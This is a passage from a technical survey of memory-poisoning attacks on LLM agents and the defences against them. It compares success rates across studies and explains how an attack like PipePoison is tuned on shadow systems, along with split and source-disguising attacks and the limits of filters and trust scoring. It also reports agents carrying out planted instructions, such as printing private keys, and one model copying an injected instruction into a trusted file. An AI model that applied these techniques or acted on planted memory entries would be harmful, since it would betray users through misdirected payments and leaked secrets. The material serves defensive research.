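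Dash and colleagues measure later behaviour only among attempts in which the write succeeded, so their two rates can be multiplied. The columns for all attempts below show the results:

| Attack class | OpenClaw acted, if saved | OpenClaw acted, all attempts | HERMES acted, if saved | HERMES acted, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | 44.23% | 8.1% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
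| Conditional command insertion | 13.79% | 9.4% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | 11.31% | 5.1% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | 5.93% | 0.5% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent insertion | 11.72% | 3.7% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Not applicable | Not applicable | 61.67% | 36.0% |

Averaged across attack classes, the attacks worked from start to finish in about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. HERMES saved false facts more often than explicit commands, but it acted on saved commands so much more often that attacks using commands had the higher overall success rate.

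### Rates that start partway through

Some high success rates exclude attempts that failed at an earlier stage. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent first read hostile material, such as a note naming a different recipient for future expense summaries. The researchers then removed the material and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. When the attack came from outside content, agents made the attacker's choice in 59.38% to 76.39% of the cases in which the attacker's rule had entered memory.

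The set-up also made saving more likely. The first task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and if the rule didn't reach memory, the researchers allowed one follow-up request. Wang and colleagues warn that their rates don't apply to all attempts. In about 56% of cases where a rule was in memory, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping. This suggests that users would often miss the attack.

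In a smaller test, the same researchers exposed the agent to the attack once per attempt and counted every attempt. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, viewed web pages on which a seller's image contained an instruction to remember and favour that seller. It saved the rule in 52.5% of cases and later favoured the seller in 40% of all cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. In six cases it favoured the seller although the researchers had found no complete rule in memory, so their check may have missed some entries.

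Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, skipped the write stage. They put payloads directly into the instruction and preference files that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read as memory. They had first tried to get agents to overwrite these files using outside content, but reported that such attacks "do not trivially succeed" and gave no rate. The table shows how often each model did what the payload wanted during one ordinary task:

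| Model | Write code that prints a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a certain credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so a single trial changes it by ten percentage points. The payloads were also in different files, which could account for some of the differences between columns. For the flawed package, GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction but didn't run the installation, so its zero doesn't indicate resistance. In one example, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

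A payload can also remain in memory after a model refuses to follow it. Gadgil and colleagues gave models a task, then an unrelated session, then a task similar to the first. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the instruction to expose a key in both tasks, but in all ten runs it left the instruction in the memory file, where a weaker model could later read it. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the instruction in 60% of first tasks and 100% of second tasks. The researchers attribute the rise to code left by the first task, which made the same step look normal in the second.

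### Tuning one text for all three stages

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that improving an attack at one stage can weaken it at another. The researchers tested four earlier attacks, including those from *Zombie Agents* and *Hidden in Memory*, on four memory systems. Tuning the attacker's text for recall reduced average write success from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also rewrote the text, which removed some of the benefit of tuning. Retrieval success was 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into the store, but 77.9% after the systems had processed it.

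The researchers then designed PipePoison, an attack that tunes one text for writing, recall and use together. The attacker never contacts the target. Instead, they build "shadow systems", which are agents with memory that run on the attacker's own computers, and fill each with 1,000 invented ordinary memories. They run each draft through a shadow system and calculate three scores:

- w, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the attacker's meaning and key terms survive in the stored entry.
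- r is 1 if a test question retrieves that entry and 0 if it doesn't.
- u, from 0 to 1, compares how closely the agent's behaviour matches the attacker's aim with and without the entry.

The attacker uses these scores to calculate a loss for each stage:

write loss = 1 − w

recall loss = w(1 − r)

use loss = wr(1 − u)

The attacker next improves the stage with the largest loss. If w is 0.4 and r is 0, the losses are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the attacker works on writing, because improving recall helps little while the stored entry has lost most of its meaning. If w then rises to 0.9 while r stays at 0, the losses become 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and the attacker switches to recall. A model revises only the guidance for the chosen stage and writes a new draft.

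On one system, the attack succeeded 43% of the time when the attacker learned only whether each draft had worked. Separate scores for each stage raised this to 52%, and linking them through the three losses raised it to 73%.

The main test covered 12 combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems, including LangMem and Mem0. The attacker practised on a copy of each combination. Each target had 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers, and recalled five entries per question. Zang and colleagues also adapted six earlier attacks so that they could enter only through outside text:

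| Attack | Write success | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| MINJA | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| ER-MIA | 38.0% | 71.2% | 29.0% |
| Zombie Agents | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |

End-to-end success here means that the agent's answer or actions matched the attacker's aim. Without an attack, this happened in 0.35% of cases. The tasks came from tests of conversational memory. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the agent to remember a false budget for a party, which is less demanding than getting it to make a payment.

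Multiplying these stage rates doesn't give the end-to-end rate. For PipePoison, 76.1% × 94.2% is 71.7%, already below the end-to-end rate of 73.4%. The retrieval figure counts any entry made from the attacker's text, even one that lost the false claim. Entries that kept the claim were probably recalled more often than average.

PipePoison also worked on systems the attacker hadn't practised on. After tuning on three practice systems, called shadow systems, it succeeded 58% to 74% of the time on other configurations. Success was 58% to 64% when the target used both a new pairing of models and a new combination of agent framework and memory system. The method focuses its tuning on the shadow systems and stages where a draft is weakest. Without this focus, success on unfamiliar systems fell from between 67% and 69% to between 41% and 45%. Tuning to a stricter target score raised success on a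 matching system from 73% to 91%, but reduced it to between 46% and 58% on other systems because the text became too specific.

The researchers also varied the conditions on the target's side, using one matching system and three that differed from the shadow systems:

- With 3,000 ordinary memories instead of 1,000, end-to-end success was still 59% to 69%.
- When the agent recalled only one entry, success was 34% to 39%. It rose to between 67% and 73% with five entries and changed little after that.
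- When the tool returned ten items instead of one, success fell from 71–76% to 47–52%, mainly because the agent was less likely to save the attacker's claim.

The eight defences that Zang and colleagues tested left success at 41% to 66%.

### Measuring a whole series of tasks

PipePoison's test consists of one question on the attacker's chosen subject. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues followed agents through 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks in separate sessions that share one memory. Of these, 93 each stay within one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging), and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed tasks after the memory system has processed an average of about 48 ordinary conversations.

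The attacker's text normally appears once, in a tool result during the first task. Its aims include sending $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. The researchers tuned the text in a separate practice environment. The first four columns of results below show BRT, the rate across all later tasks, and the last shows BR, the share of trajectories affected at least once:

| System | One domain, untuned | One domain, tuned | Mixed domains | Mixed, with history | Trajectories affected, with history |
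|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 21.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

MemoryDojo calculates retrieval success over all runs, including those in which the write failed. The end-to-end rate is retrieval success multiplied by the share of recalls that led to the attacker's action. Multiplying by write success as well would count failed writes twice. For Letta with tuned text, the rate is 72.21% × 64.06%, or 46.26%.

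Most of the mixed-domain tasks had little to do with the attacker's aim, so the lower rates there don't necessarily mean that agents resisted better. On tasks in the targeted domain, agents still carried out the aim 11% to 38% of the time, compared with 0% to 6.4% on other tasks.

Adding a history mainly reduced recall. Memora's retrieval success fell from 74% to 44%, but it still acted on about one recall in nine. Letta's retrieval success fell from 56% to 8%, and it never acted on the text. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core memory.

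Even a low rate per task can affect many trajectories. If each task independently had a 5% chance of triggering the attacker's action, the chance of at least one such action in 20 tasks would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

In Memora, the attack succeeded on 5.3% of tasks and at least once in 45% of trajectories. Some trajectories were much shorter than 20 tasks, and the attacker's actions tended to cluster in the same ones. This clustering was strongest in Letta. With untuned text in one domain, Letta carried out the attacker's aim on 15.3% of tasks, but these came from only 16.7% of trajectories, in which the agent obeyed on task after task.

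### How planted memories persist and spread

To see why a payload keeps coming back, Yang and colleagues recorded which entries held it before each later task. They call it persistence when the agent recalls an original planted entry, one that the system wrote or changed in the session with the attacker's text. They call it propagation when the agent recalls a later entry that has also picked up the payload. The shop's agent could create such an entry by saving a record of paying the false account.

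MemoryDojo leaves recalled text out of the record used for the next write, so the system can't copy an old memory directly into a new one. The payload still spread to new memories in all five systems. With untuned text, these later entries were present in 18% to 40% of the sessions in which the agent recalled the payload, often alongside an original. Tuning the text raised this range to 37% to 63%.

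An attack's success also depends on how the memory system searches. Graphiti stored at least part of the untuned payload in 98% of runs but retrieved it for only 33% of later tasks, because its search returns short facts about relationships instead of the original session text. Memora's search could return a harmless fact and then follow its link to the session containing the payload.

The tuned text was sometimes less effective when it arrived halfway through a trajectory. Letta's rate fell from 46% to 7%, but Mem0's rose from 21% to 25%. The results also depended on the model. All the tuning used GPT-5.6-Luna. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent obeyed on 49% of tasks when it used Memora, but on only 0.3% when it used Graphiti.

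### What six existing memories did to MINJA

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether MINJA still works when an agent already has relevant memories. As in the original tests, the attacker tried to swap one patient's data for another's. The agent recalled three earlier exchanges for each question.

MINJA succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B with an empty memory store and two attack queries. When the researchers added six ordinary exchanges, including two about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. Doubling the number of attack queries made little difference.

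The attack succeeded more often when the agent recalled more exchanges, reaching 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama with ten. The store held six ordinary exchanges and four from the attacker, so recalling ten would have returned everything in it. Even then, the models often followed the correct examples.

The test covered only one pair of patients, 50 versions of the attack and two older models. The agent also ranked exchanges by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This measure favoured ordinary questions about the patient, because the attacker's queries also contained the other patient's number.

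The size of the store probably matters less than whether it holds correct entries on the attacker's subject. A million records about other patients would rank below a planted record about the targeted patient. This fits the original MINJA tests, in which extra ordinary queries weakened the attack much more on one set of health records than on the other. Sunil and colleagues, however, argue that a real hospital system would be very hard to attack in this way because it has far more records.

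### Which rate should a developer use?

The main measures count different things and leave out different failures:

| Study | What counts as success | Which cases count | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | The agent acts on the payload in one later session | All attempts | 0.5% to 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent makes the attacker's choice in a later task | Attacks through outside content, if the rule entered memory | 59% to 76% |
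| Gadgil and colleagues | The agent does what the payload wants | Payload already in a memory file | 0% to 100% |
| Zang and colleagues | The agent's answer or actions match the attacker's aim | All PipePoison attempts on matching systems | 66% to 80% |
| Yang and colleagues | The agent carries out the attacker's aim | Every later task | 0% to 49% |
| Sunil and colleagues | The agent uses the wrong patient's data | One question about the chosen patient | 0% to 62% |

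The same attack can also have very different success rates on different tasks. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentPoison, MINJA and MemPoison, and counted each attack as successful when poisoned memory made an agent fail a task that it completed with clean memory. Success rates were 2.5% to 28% on AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks, and 42% to 67% on airline and retail customer service tasks.

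Zou and colleagues also found that a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more damage. For example, a misdirected payment for printer paper and one for a year's stock would each count as one success. The researchers measured damage as the increase in the share of a task's requirements that the agent failed to meet. Compared with random selection, choosing changes to memory by their success rate raised success by 17.8 percentage points but increased damage by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing changes by the damage they caused increased damage by 0.100.

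There is good evidence that headline rates can exaggerate the risk. Every test begins after the agent has been exposed to the attacker's material, and none measures how often that happens in ordinary use. Some tests also start with the payload already in memory or with few competing entries. PipePoison's main tests used GPT-5.4, which saved far more planted claims than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study of sleeper memory poisoning. PipePoison's 73.4% rate might be lower on a more resistant model.

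But success rates for untuned text aren't a safe guide either, because attackers can revise their text before using it. PipePoison needed an average of 5 to 28 rounds of revision, depending on the test, and no contact with the target. An attacker can also publish one page for many agents to read, so even an attack that works on 0.5% of agents would succeed 50 times if 10,000 of them read the page.

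Tuned attacks give the more relevant rate for a question about exactly what the attacker has targeted. PipePoison's rate stayed near 60% or higher with 3,000 ordinary memories, so a full store alone offers little protection. MemoryDojo's 5.3% is more useful for estimating how much of an agent's work a single exposure might affect. The shop's agent may handle hundreds of requests unrelated to the supplier's bank details, which would lower the average rate. The owner would lose money on the few requests that concern the supplier's account, which are also the most likely to retrieve the false number.

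## Can checks at the time of saving keep planted memories out?

Dash and colleagues point out that agents typically save whatever the model selects, with no validation step first. A developer could add one, and it would have an advantage over checks at recall because the original web page or e-mail is often still available. But it has to assess each entry before the user's later questions are known. Its accuracy depends largely on what information it has besides the entry itself.

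### Filters that look only at wording

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. If the model assigns the text's N tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N)

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/75 would have a perplexity of 75. A filter can discard entries whose perplexity is above a set limit, because odd strings of optimised tokens have a higher perplexity than fluent sentences.

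Two 2026 papers named *MemPoison* tested such filters. Hongtao Wang and colleagues, who designed the attack with triggers that look like names, used the older model GPT-2 to score each entry before saving it. The table shows end-to-end success for three attacks, and accuracy on ordinary questions during theirs:

| Perplexity limit | AgentPoison | MINJA | Name-like trigger | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
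|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0% | 4% | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 78% |
| 150 | 17% | 28% | 87% | 85% |
| 200 | 39% | 36% | 88% | 86% |

The strictest limit cut the name-like trigger's success rate by more than half, but it also discarded harmless entries that the agent needed. These tests probably used word-for-word storage, because placing the trigger next to the payload without a linking sentence succeeded 59% of the time at the loosest limit, whereas it had never worked on Mem0 or LangMem, even without a filter.

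Jifeng Gao and colleagues found a worse trade-off in the other paper titled *MemPoison*. Their perplexity filter reduced attack success only from 63% to 59%, and it lowered accuracy on clean tasks from 94% to 61%. Ordinary work memories contain web addresses, server names and settings that a language model scores as improbable, while a false statement can be fluent enough to pass the filter.

Another defense is to have a second model paraphrase each entry before the agent saves it. This should destroy any exact wording the attack needs, although paraphrasers, like memory systems, tend to keep names. Hongtao Wang and colleagues made their test harder for the attacker by paraphrasing later queries too. AgentPoison never succeeded, and MINJA succeeded 27% to 30% of the time, but the name-like trigger still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the paraphrasing model.

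Accuracy on ordinary questions was 76% to 82%, compared with about 90% when the personal assistant was tested without a defense. Paraphrasing also adds a model call for every entry and every query. Even a perfect paraphrase wouldn't help the shop, because the reworded notice would still contain the false account number.

### Why instruction detectors miss false facts

Prompt-injection detectors look for instructions aimed at the model. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench, their benchmark of memory attacks, and also retrained or adapted three for memory poisoning. The table separates strong-signal attacks, which contain detectable wording, from weak-signal ones, such as false facts.

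| Defence | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

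PromptArmor, using a 70-billion-parameter language model, did best overall, but it still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, and adapting it didn't help. Retraining PIGuard more than doubled its detection of weak-signal attacks but also made it flag 16 times as many harmless texts. A false bank notice contains no instruction to detect and would look much like an honest one.

The weak-signal figures combine several kinds of attack. Karunanidhi tested plain false statements on their own, using a memory product from his own company. Its four screening stages are basic format checks, a search for passwords and other sensitive data, rules that match known injection patterns, and a language-model classifier for untrusted or suspicious text. The screening refused none of the 360 false statements, although it detected 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

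A detector told to look for memory manipulation can do somewhat better. Zang and colleagues placed three filters between an agent's tools and its memory, then tested them against PipePoison, their attack tuned to get a planted memory saved, recalled and used. Without a defence, the attack succeeded end to end 67% to 73% of the time. A perplexity filter had little effect. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, reduced success to between 59% and 63%, and a GPT-5.4 detector aimed at attempts to manipulate long-term memory reduced it to between 51% and 57%. The attacker hadn't practised against any of these filters, and practising against the detector might recover some of the lost success.

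### False alarms on ordinary text

Even a low rate of false alarms matters because hostile texts are rare. Suppose the shop's agent reads 10,000 texts in a year, ten of which contain a weak-signal attack. At its original rates, PromptArmor would catch about four of the ten and flag about 100 harmless texts. If the agent discarded everything flagged, it would lose about 25 harmless texts for every attack it stopped.

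*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured such side effects without any attacks. The tests used Mem0 and five long conversations, with 750 turns and 255 questions in each of three runs. A filter with eight patterns for suspicious phrases never blocked anything. A detector that asked a language model whether each turn was suspicious blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) and increased token use by 1.5%. Neither caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

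Those conversations were ordinary chat, which contains few of the invoices, settings and tool results that a working agent reads. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo's tool-use tasks in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69% to 41.5%. Bhowmik also didn't test whether the inexpensive detector would catch an attack.

### Comparing a new entry with existing memories

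A check can see more if it receives the agent's existing memories as well as the new text. Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,227 attack cases with ten language models. Their consistency check compares each new entry with trusted memories already in the store:

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update wording

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Mismatch means details such as web or e-mail addresses differ, and update wording includes words such as "replace" and "switch". The check calculates the risk against every available trusted memory and rejects the entry if the highest risk exceeds 0.58.

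Suppose the check treats account numbers like addresses, and a false bank notice has a word overlap of 0.6 with the supplier's real details. If the notice also gives a different number and says that it replaces the old one, the risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the check rejects it. But an honest notice with the same wording would get the same score, so the shop would also miss a real change of account.

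The next table shows the share of later tasks on which the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. "Single" attacks use one openly harmful entry, "split" attacks spread the harm over several entries, and "dormant" attacks use an entry that matters only in a particular later situation.

| Check at saving | Single | Split | Dormant | Accuracy on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
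| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Novelty filter | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 93.27% |
| Language-model judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |

The novelty filter rejects entries with many words, names or addresses that trusted memories don't contain. The language-model judge receives the new entry, a label for its source and a summary of existing memory. It did best against dormant attacks, perhaps because it could recognise a suspicious standing rule even when the rule didn't contradict any stored memory.

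These checks look much better than the detectors in MPBench, but Gao and colleagues allowed them more false alarms. They set adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless entries, which allows a false alarm rate of roughly 15%, compared with PromptArmor's original 1%.

The high accuracy on clean tasks also understates the harm from rejecting legitimate updates. The consistency check and novelty filter admitted the original background information without screening it, and the clean tasks didn't depend on later updates. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues moved essential facts into later updates and used a check that rejected every update. The attacker's answer appeared only 3.7% of the time, but the agent completed 2.2% of the tasks correctly.

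Zang and colleagues also found that existing memories help defend against planted ones. Merging contradictory entries reduced PipePoison's success to between 41% and 48%, the largest reduction among their eight defences. But the correct answers were already in the agent's memory. If the shop has never dealt with a supplier before, the agent has no earlier record to check a false account number against.

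### Entries that do harm only together

An attacker can also split a false claim into parts that each look harmless. In the shop example, the attacker might mention in one message that the supplier has two accounts, say in a second that payments to the newer one clear faster, and give its number in a third. Each message could pass a check on its own. If the agent later recalls all three, it may pay the newer account.

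The consistency check reduced the success of single-entry attacks by about nine-tenths, and of split attacks by only a little over half. The check can compare each part of a split attack only with earlier parts. To stop the attack at the first message, it would have to reject an ordinary statement that the supplier has two accounts.

Gao and colleagues tested how much the parts depended on one another by removing entries from what the agent recalled and asking the question again. For two entries, they calculated:

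interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

Suppose an attack needs both entries, A and B, and stopping it counts as an effect of 1. Removing either entry or both stops the attack, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the attack needs only A, removing B has no effect, so the interaction is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

Removing all the parts had an average effect of 0.478, while the interaction averaged 0.176. The two figures would have been equal if every attack had needed all its parts. The gap suggests that in many cases one part caused most of the harm, possibly the one with the attacker's address. If a check can identify that part, some split attacks may be easier to catch than the description suggests.

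### Narrower saving policies

A developer can also limit what the agent is allowed to save. In MPBench, HERMES's permissive policy let in far more false facts than OpenClaw's stricter one. Claude Opus 4.6 saved few planted memories even in HERMES, so the choice of model matters too. Dash and colleagues recommend policies that specify what an agent may and may not store, instead of asking it to save anything "important".

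*Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant with a policy of this kind. The assistant saves something to the user's profile only if a model assigns a confidence score of at least 0.8 that the speaker either asked it to or openly stated a permanent fact or preference of their own. For example, it saves a usual budget of forty dollars, but it applies a sixty-dollar limit for tonight only to tonight's task. Only an explicit correction can replace a saved fact.

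This policy depends on who said something as well as what they said. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that agents should authenticate and authorise the source of each write, so that outside text can't enter memory as if the user had approved it. Under a strict version, the shop's agent wouldn't save bank details from any e-mail, even an honest one, and the owner would have to enter a real change by hand. The company links that filled in an assistant's input box could still get through. *Jarvis* keeps a separate store of past tasks, including their results and files, so a policy for the profile alone doesn't cover everything the assistant remembers.

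Models are also poor at recording what a user has agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined proposals that agents had stored even though users had never acknowledged them. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of these proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. A policy of saving only what the user has confirmed would do little good if the model writing the entry made this mistake. Software outside the model could instead record which words came from the user.

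### Scoring entries before admission

Memory admission control gives each possible entry a score and saves only those above a threshold. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe a system called A-MAC that calculates:

score = w₁ × usefulness + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × novelty + w₄ × recency + w₅ × type

The weights w₁ to w₅ add up to 1, and the system learns them and the threshold from examples. A language model rates usefulness. Confidence measures how closely the entry matches the wording of the conversation, and novelty is higher if no similar entry exists. The type score is higher for lasting information, such as preferences, than for passing moods. In tests, removing the type score reduced performance the most.

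A-MAC kept 97% of the entries worth saving, but only 42% of what it admitted was worth saving. It took about 2.6 seconds per candidate, nearly all of it for the usefulness rating. That delay might not matter if the system runs in the background after a session, but it could matter if the user is waiting.

The researchers designed A-MAC to improve memory quality, not to stop attackers, and its score could even favour a planted memory. Suppose all five weights are equal and the conversation history includes the false bank notice. The values below are invented:

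| Entry | Usefulness | Confidence | Novelty | Recency | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False account | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Real account, from January | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

The false account easily passes the 0.55 threshold that worked best in A-MAC's validation tests. Its confidence score is high because the stored entry matches the notice, even though the notice is false. When two entries conflict, A-MAC keeps the higher-scoring version and merges them. If it recalculates the old entry's recency, the false account could replace the real one.

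### Asking the user before saving

The shop owner can phone the supplier to check something that none of these programs can, but only if the owner knows that a check is needed. Gemini notified the user of the save during Rehberger's attack, and the *Jarvis* assistant also reports a save after confirming that the write succeeded. Such notices help only users who read them and recognise the problem.

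Asking the user first would keep the entry out until they approve it, but Rehberger's attack showed that an ordinary reply in the chat isn't a safe form of approval. A separate prompt, controlled by the software and showing the exact entry and its source, would be harder to exploit. It would work less well for summaries written when a session ends, because the user may already have left.

*Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, offers limited evidence on how users might react to being asked for confirmation. No participant argued against being asked before a companion used a memory, but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean participants wanted to confirm every use. The study also concerns using memories rather than saving them.

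If an agent asks for approval too often, its owner could start approving entries without reading them. The agent could ask only about changes with serious consequences, such as a new account number, and save harmless preferences automatically. Even then, the owner might approve a change requested in a convincing notice without phoning the supplier to confirm it.

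## Does ranking memories by trust as well as relevance work?

Trust-aware retrieval ranks or filters stored entries by source reliability as well as relevance, so it can keep a planted memory from reaching the model even after the agent has saved it. It works best when every entry has an accurate trust label and the agent already holds a trusted entry on the same subject. It fails when an attacker can influence the trust score or hide where an entry came from. It can also hide true information, just as TrustRank gave legitimate new websites a score of zero.

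The simplest versions multiply an entry's relevance score by its trust score, add the two, or exclude entries below a minimum trust level. Some systems also reduce an entry's trust as it ages. Others look for contradictions between entries or train a small model, called a gate, to judge whether an entry suits the current request.

### The shop's search with trust added

Without trust, the shop's search ranked entry D, the web page's false claim of a new account, above the real account in entry A. Suppose the memory system now records each entry's source and multiplies its total by a trust value between 0 and 1. Entries from the owner's own work get 1.0, and text from the web gets 0.4:

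| Entry | Total without trust | Trust | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supplier's account details | 1.70 | 1.0 | 1.70 |
| B: note on the March delivery | 1.60 | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| C: taste for short e-mails | 1.40 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| D: web page's claim of a new account | 2.65 | 0.4 | 1.06 |

Top-2 retrieval recalls A and B again, so the model receives only the real account. The attacker can't fix this with better wording, because the three parts of the total can't add up to more than 3, and 0.4 × 3 is only 1.20. Extra copies of D don't help either, because each copy has the same low trust.

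D stays out only while its trust is below 1.60/2.65, or about 0.60. At 0.62 it would displace B, and the model would see both accounts. If the agent summarises the session and attributes the new account to the owner, D's trust becomes 1.0 and it ranks first again. Models do make this kind of mistake. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which models saved memories of permissions that nobody had given, even without an attack.

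A true notice on the supplier's website would get the same score of 1.06 as D, so the agent would miss it too.

### How much should trust count?

Karunanidhi tested a memory product that adds trust to the score:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + smaller terms

Text from untrusted channels has a trust of 0, and the user's own conversations have 0.7. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks one of the user's when its lead in similarity is greater than:

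0.7 × wₜ/wₛ

With the product's default weights (wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15), the required lead is 0.175, and the false statements led the true evidence by 0.32. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the required lead to 0.544.

| Setting | Questions answered correctly | Questions with a planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust ignored | 30.0% | 100% |
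| Attack, default weights | 31.7% | 87% |
| Attack, more weight on trust | 47.5% | 2% |

The default weights made no significant difference. The higher weight on trust helped, but it can also keep the agent from finding true answers. In a second experiment, Karunanidhi removed the false statements and marked the entries containing the true answers as untrusted. The agent answered 85.8% of questions correctly when trust was ignored but only 4.2% with the higher weight, because the search didn't recall an entry containing an answer for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually admitted that it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer.

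This was a deliberately extreme case. In a more favourable test, Karunanidhi marked about a fifth of the store as untrusted. Nearly all of that fifth was harmless text that contained no answers. The higher weight raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly because it also removed irrelevant text.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work well in this system, since any weight large enough to stop a well-worded false entry would also exclude honest ones. Multiplying by trust has a similar problem. If a search scores entries by similarity alone and then multiplies the scores of untrusted entries by 0.4, no untrusted entry can outrank a trusted one with a similarity above 0.4. A store full of conversations on related subjects will usually contain several such trusted entries.

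Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many recalled entries can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this. If the shop's agent allowed one untrusted entry out of two, it would recall D and A. A true notice could then reach the model, but so could a false one, and the model would still have to decide which account to pay.

### Letting a model judge what to trust

These calculations assume that the trust values are correct. Sunil and colleagues had a model do much of the scoring for their health-records agent. It assessed the safety and relevance of each answer, and further checks looked for dangerous code and known attack patterns, such as instructions to use another patient's record. Together, these produced a trust score between 0 and 1, which then fell as the entry aged. At recall, the system excluded entries with scores below a threshold and ranked the others by both similarity and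 trust.

The researchers ran 101 attack queries against this defence, and it failed in opposite ways with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 entries reached the memory check, none scored above 0.4, and the system rejected them all. This kept the attacker out but left the agent with no memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system saved 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those came from the attacker.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that developers need to set trust thresholds carefully. A lower threshold might have let some useful entries through in the first run. But in the second, every saved entry, planted or harmless, had a perfect score of 1.0, so neither a threshold nor ranking by trust could have separated them. One of the defence's checks also compared answers with the correct ones in the dataset, an advantage that a working agent lacks.

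Attackers can word false statements so that a model trusts them. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, had a model estimate the reliability of statements from how confident they sounded. False statements scored 0.25 on average when hedged and 0.96 when phrased as confirmed facts.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this problem. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested content-based trust scoring on eight models. Direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time without a defence, and trust scoring stopped them all. But attacks that disguised where the material came from, by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several entries that agreed, succeeded 68% of the time with or without trust scoring.

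In a smaller test with three models, Louck had each model rate entries for maliciousness from 0 to 100 and varied the score at which the system blocked them:

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
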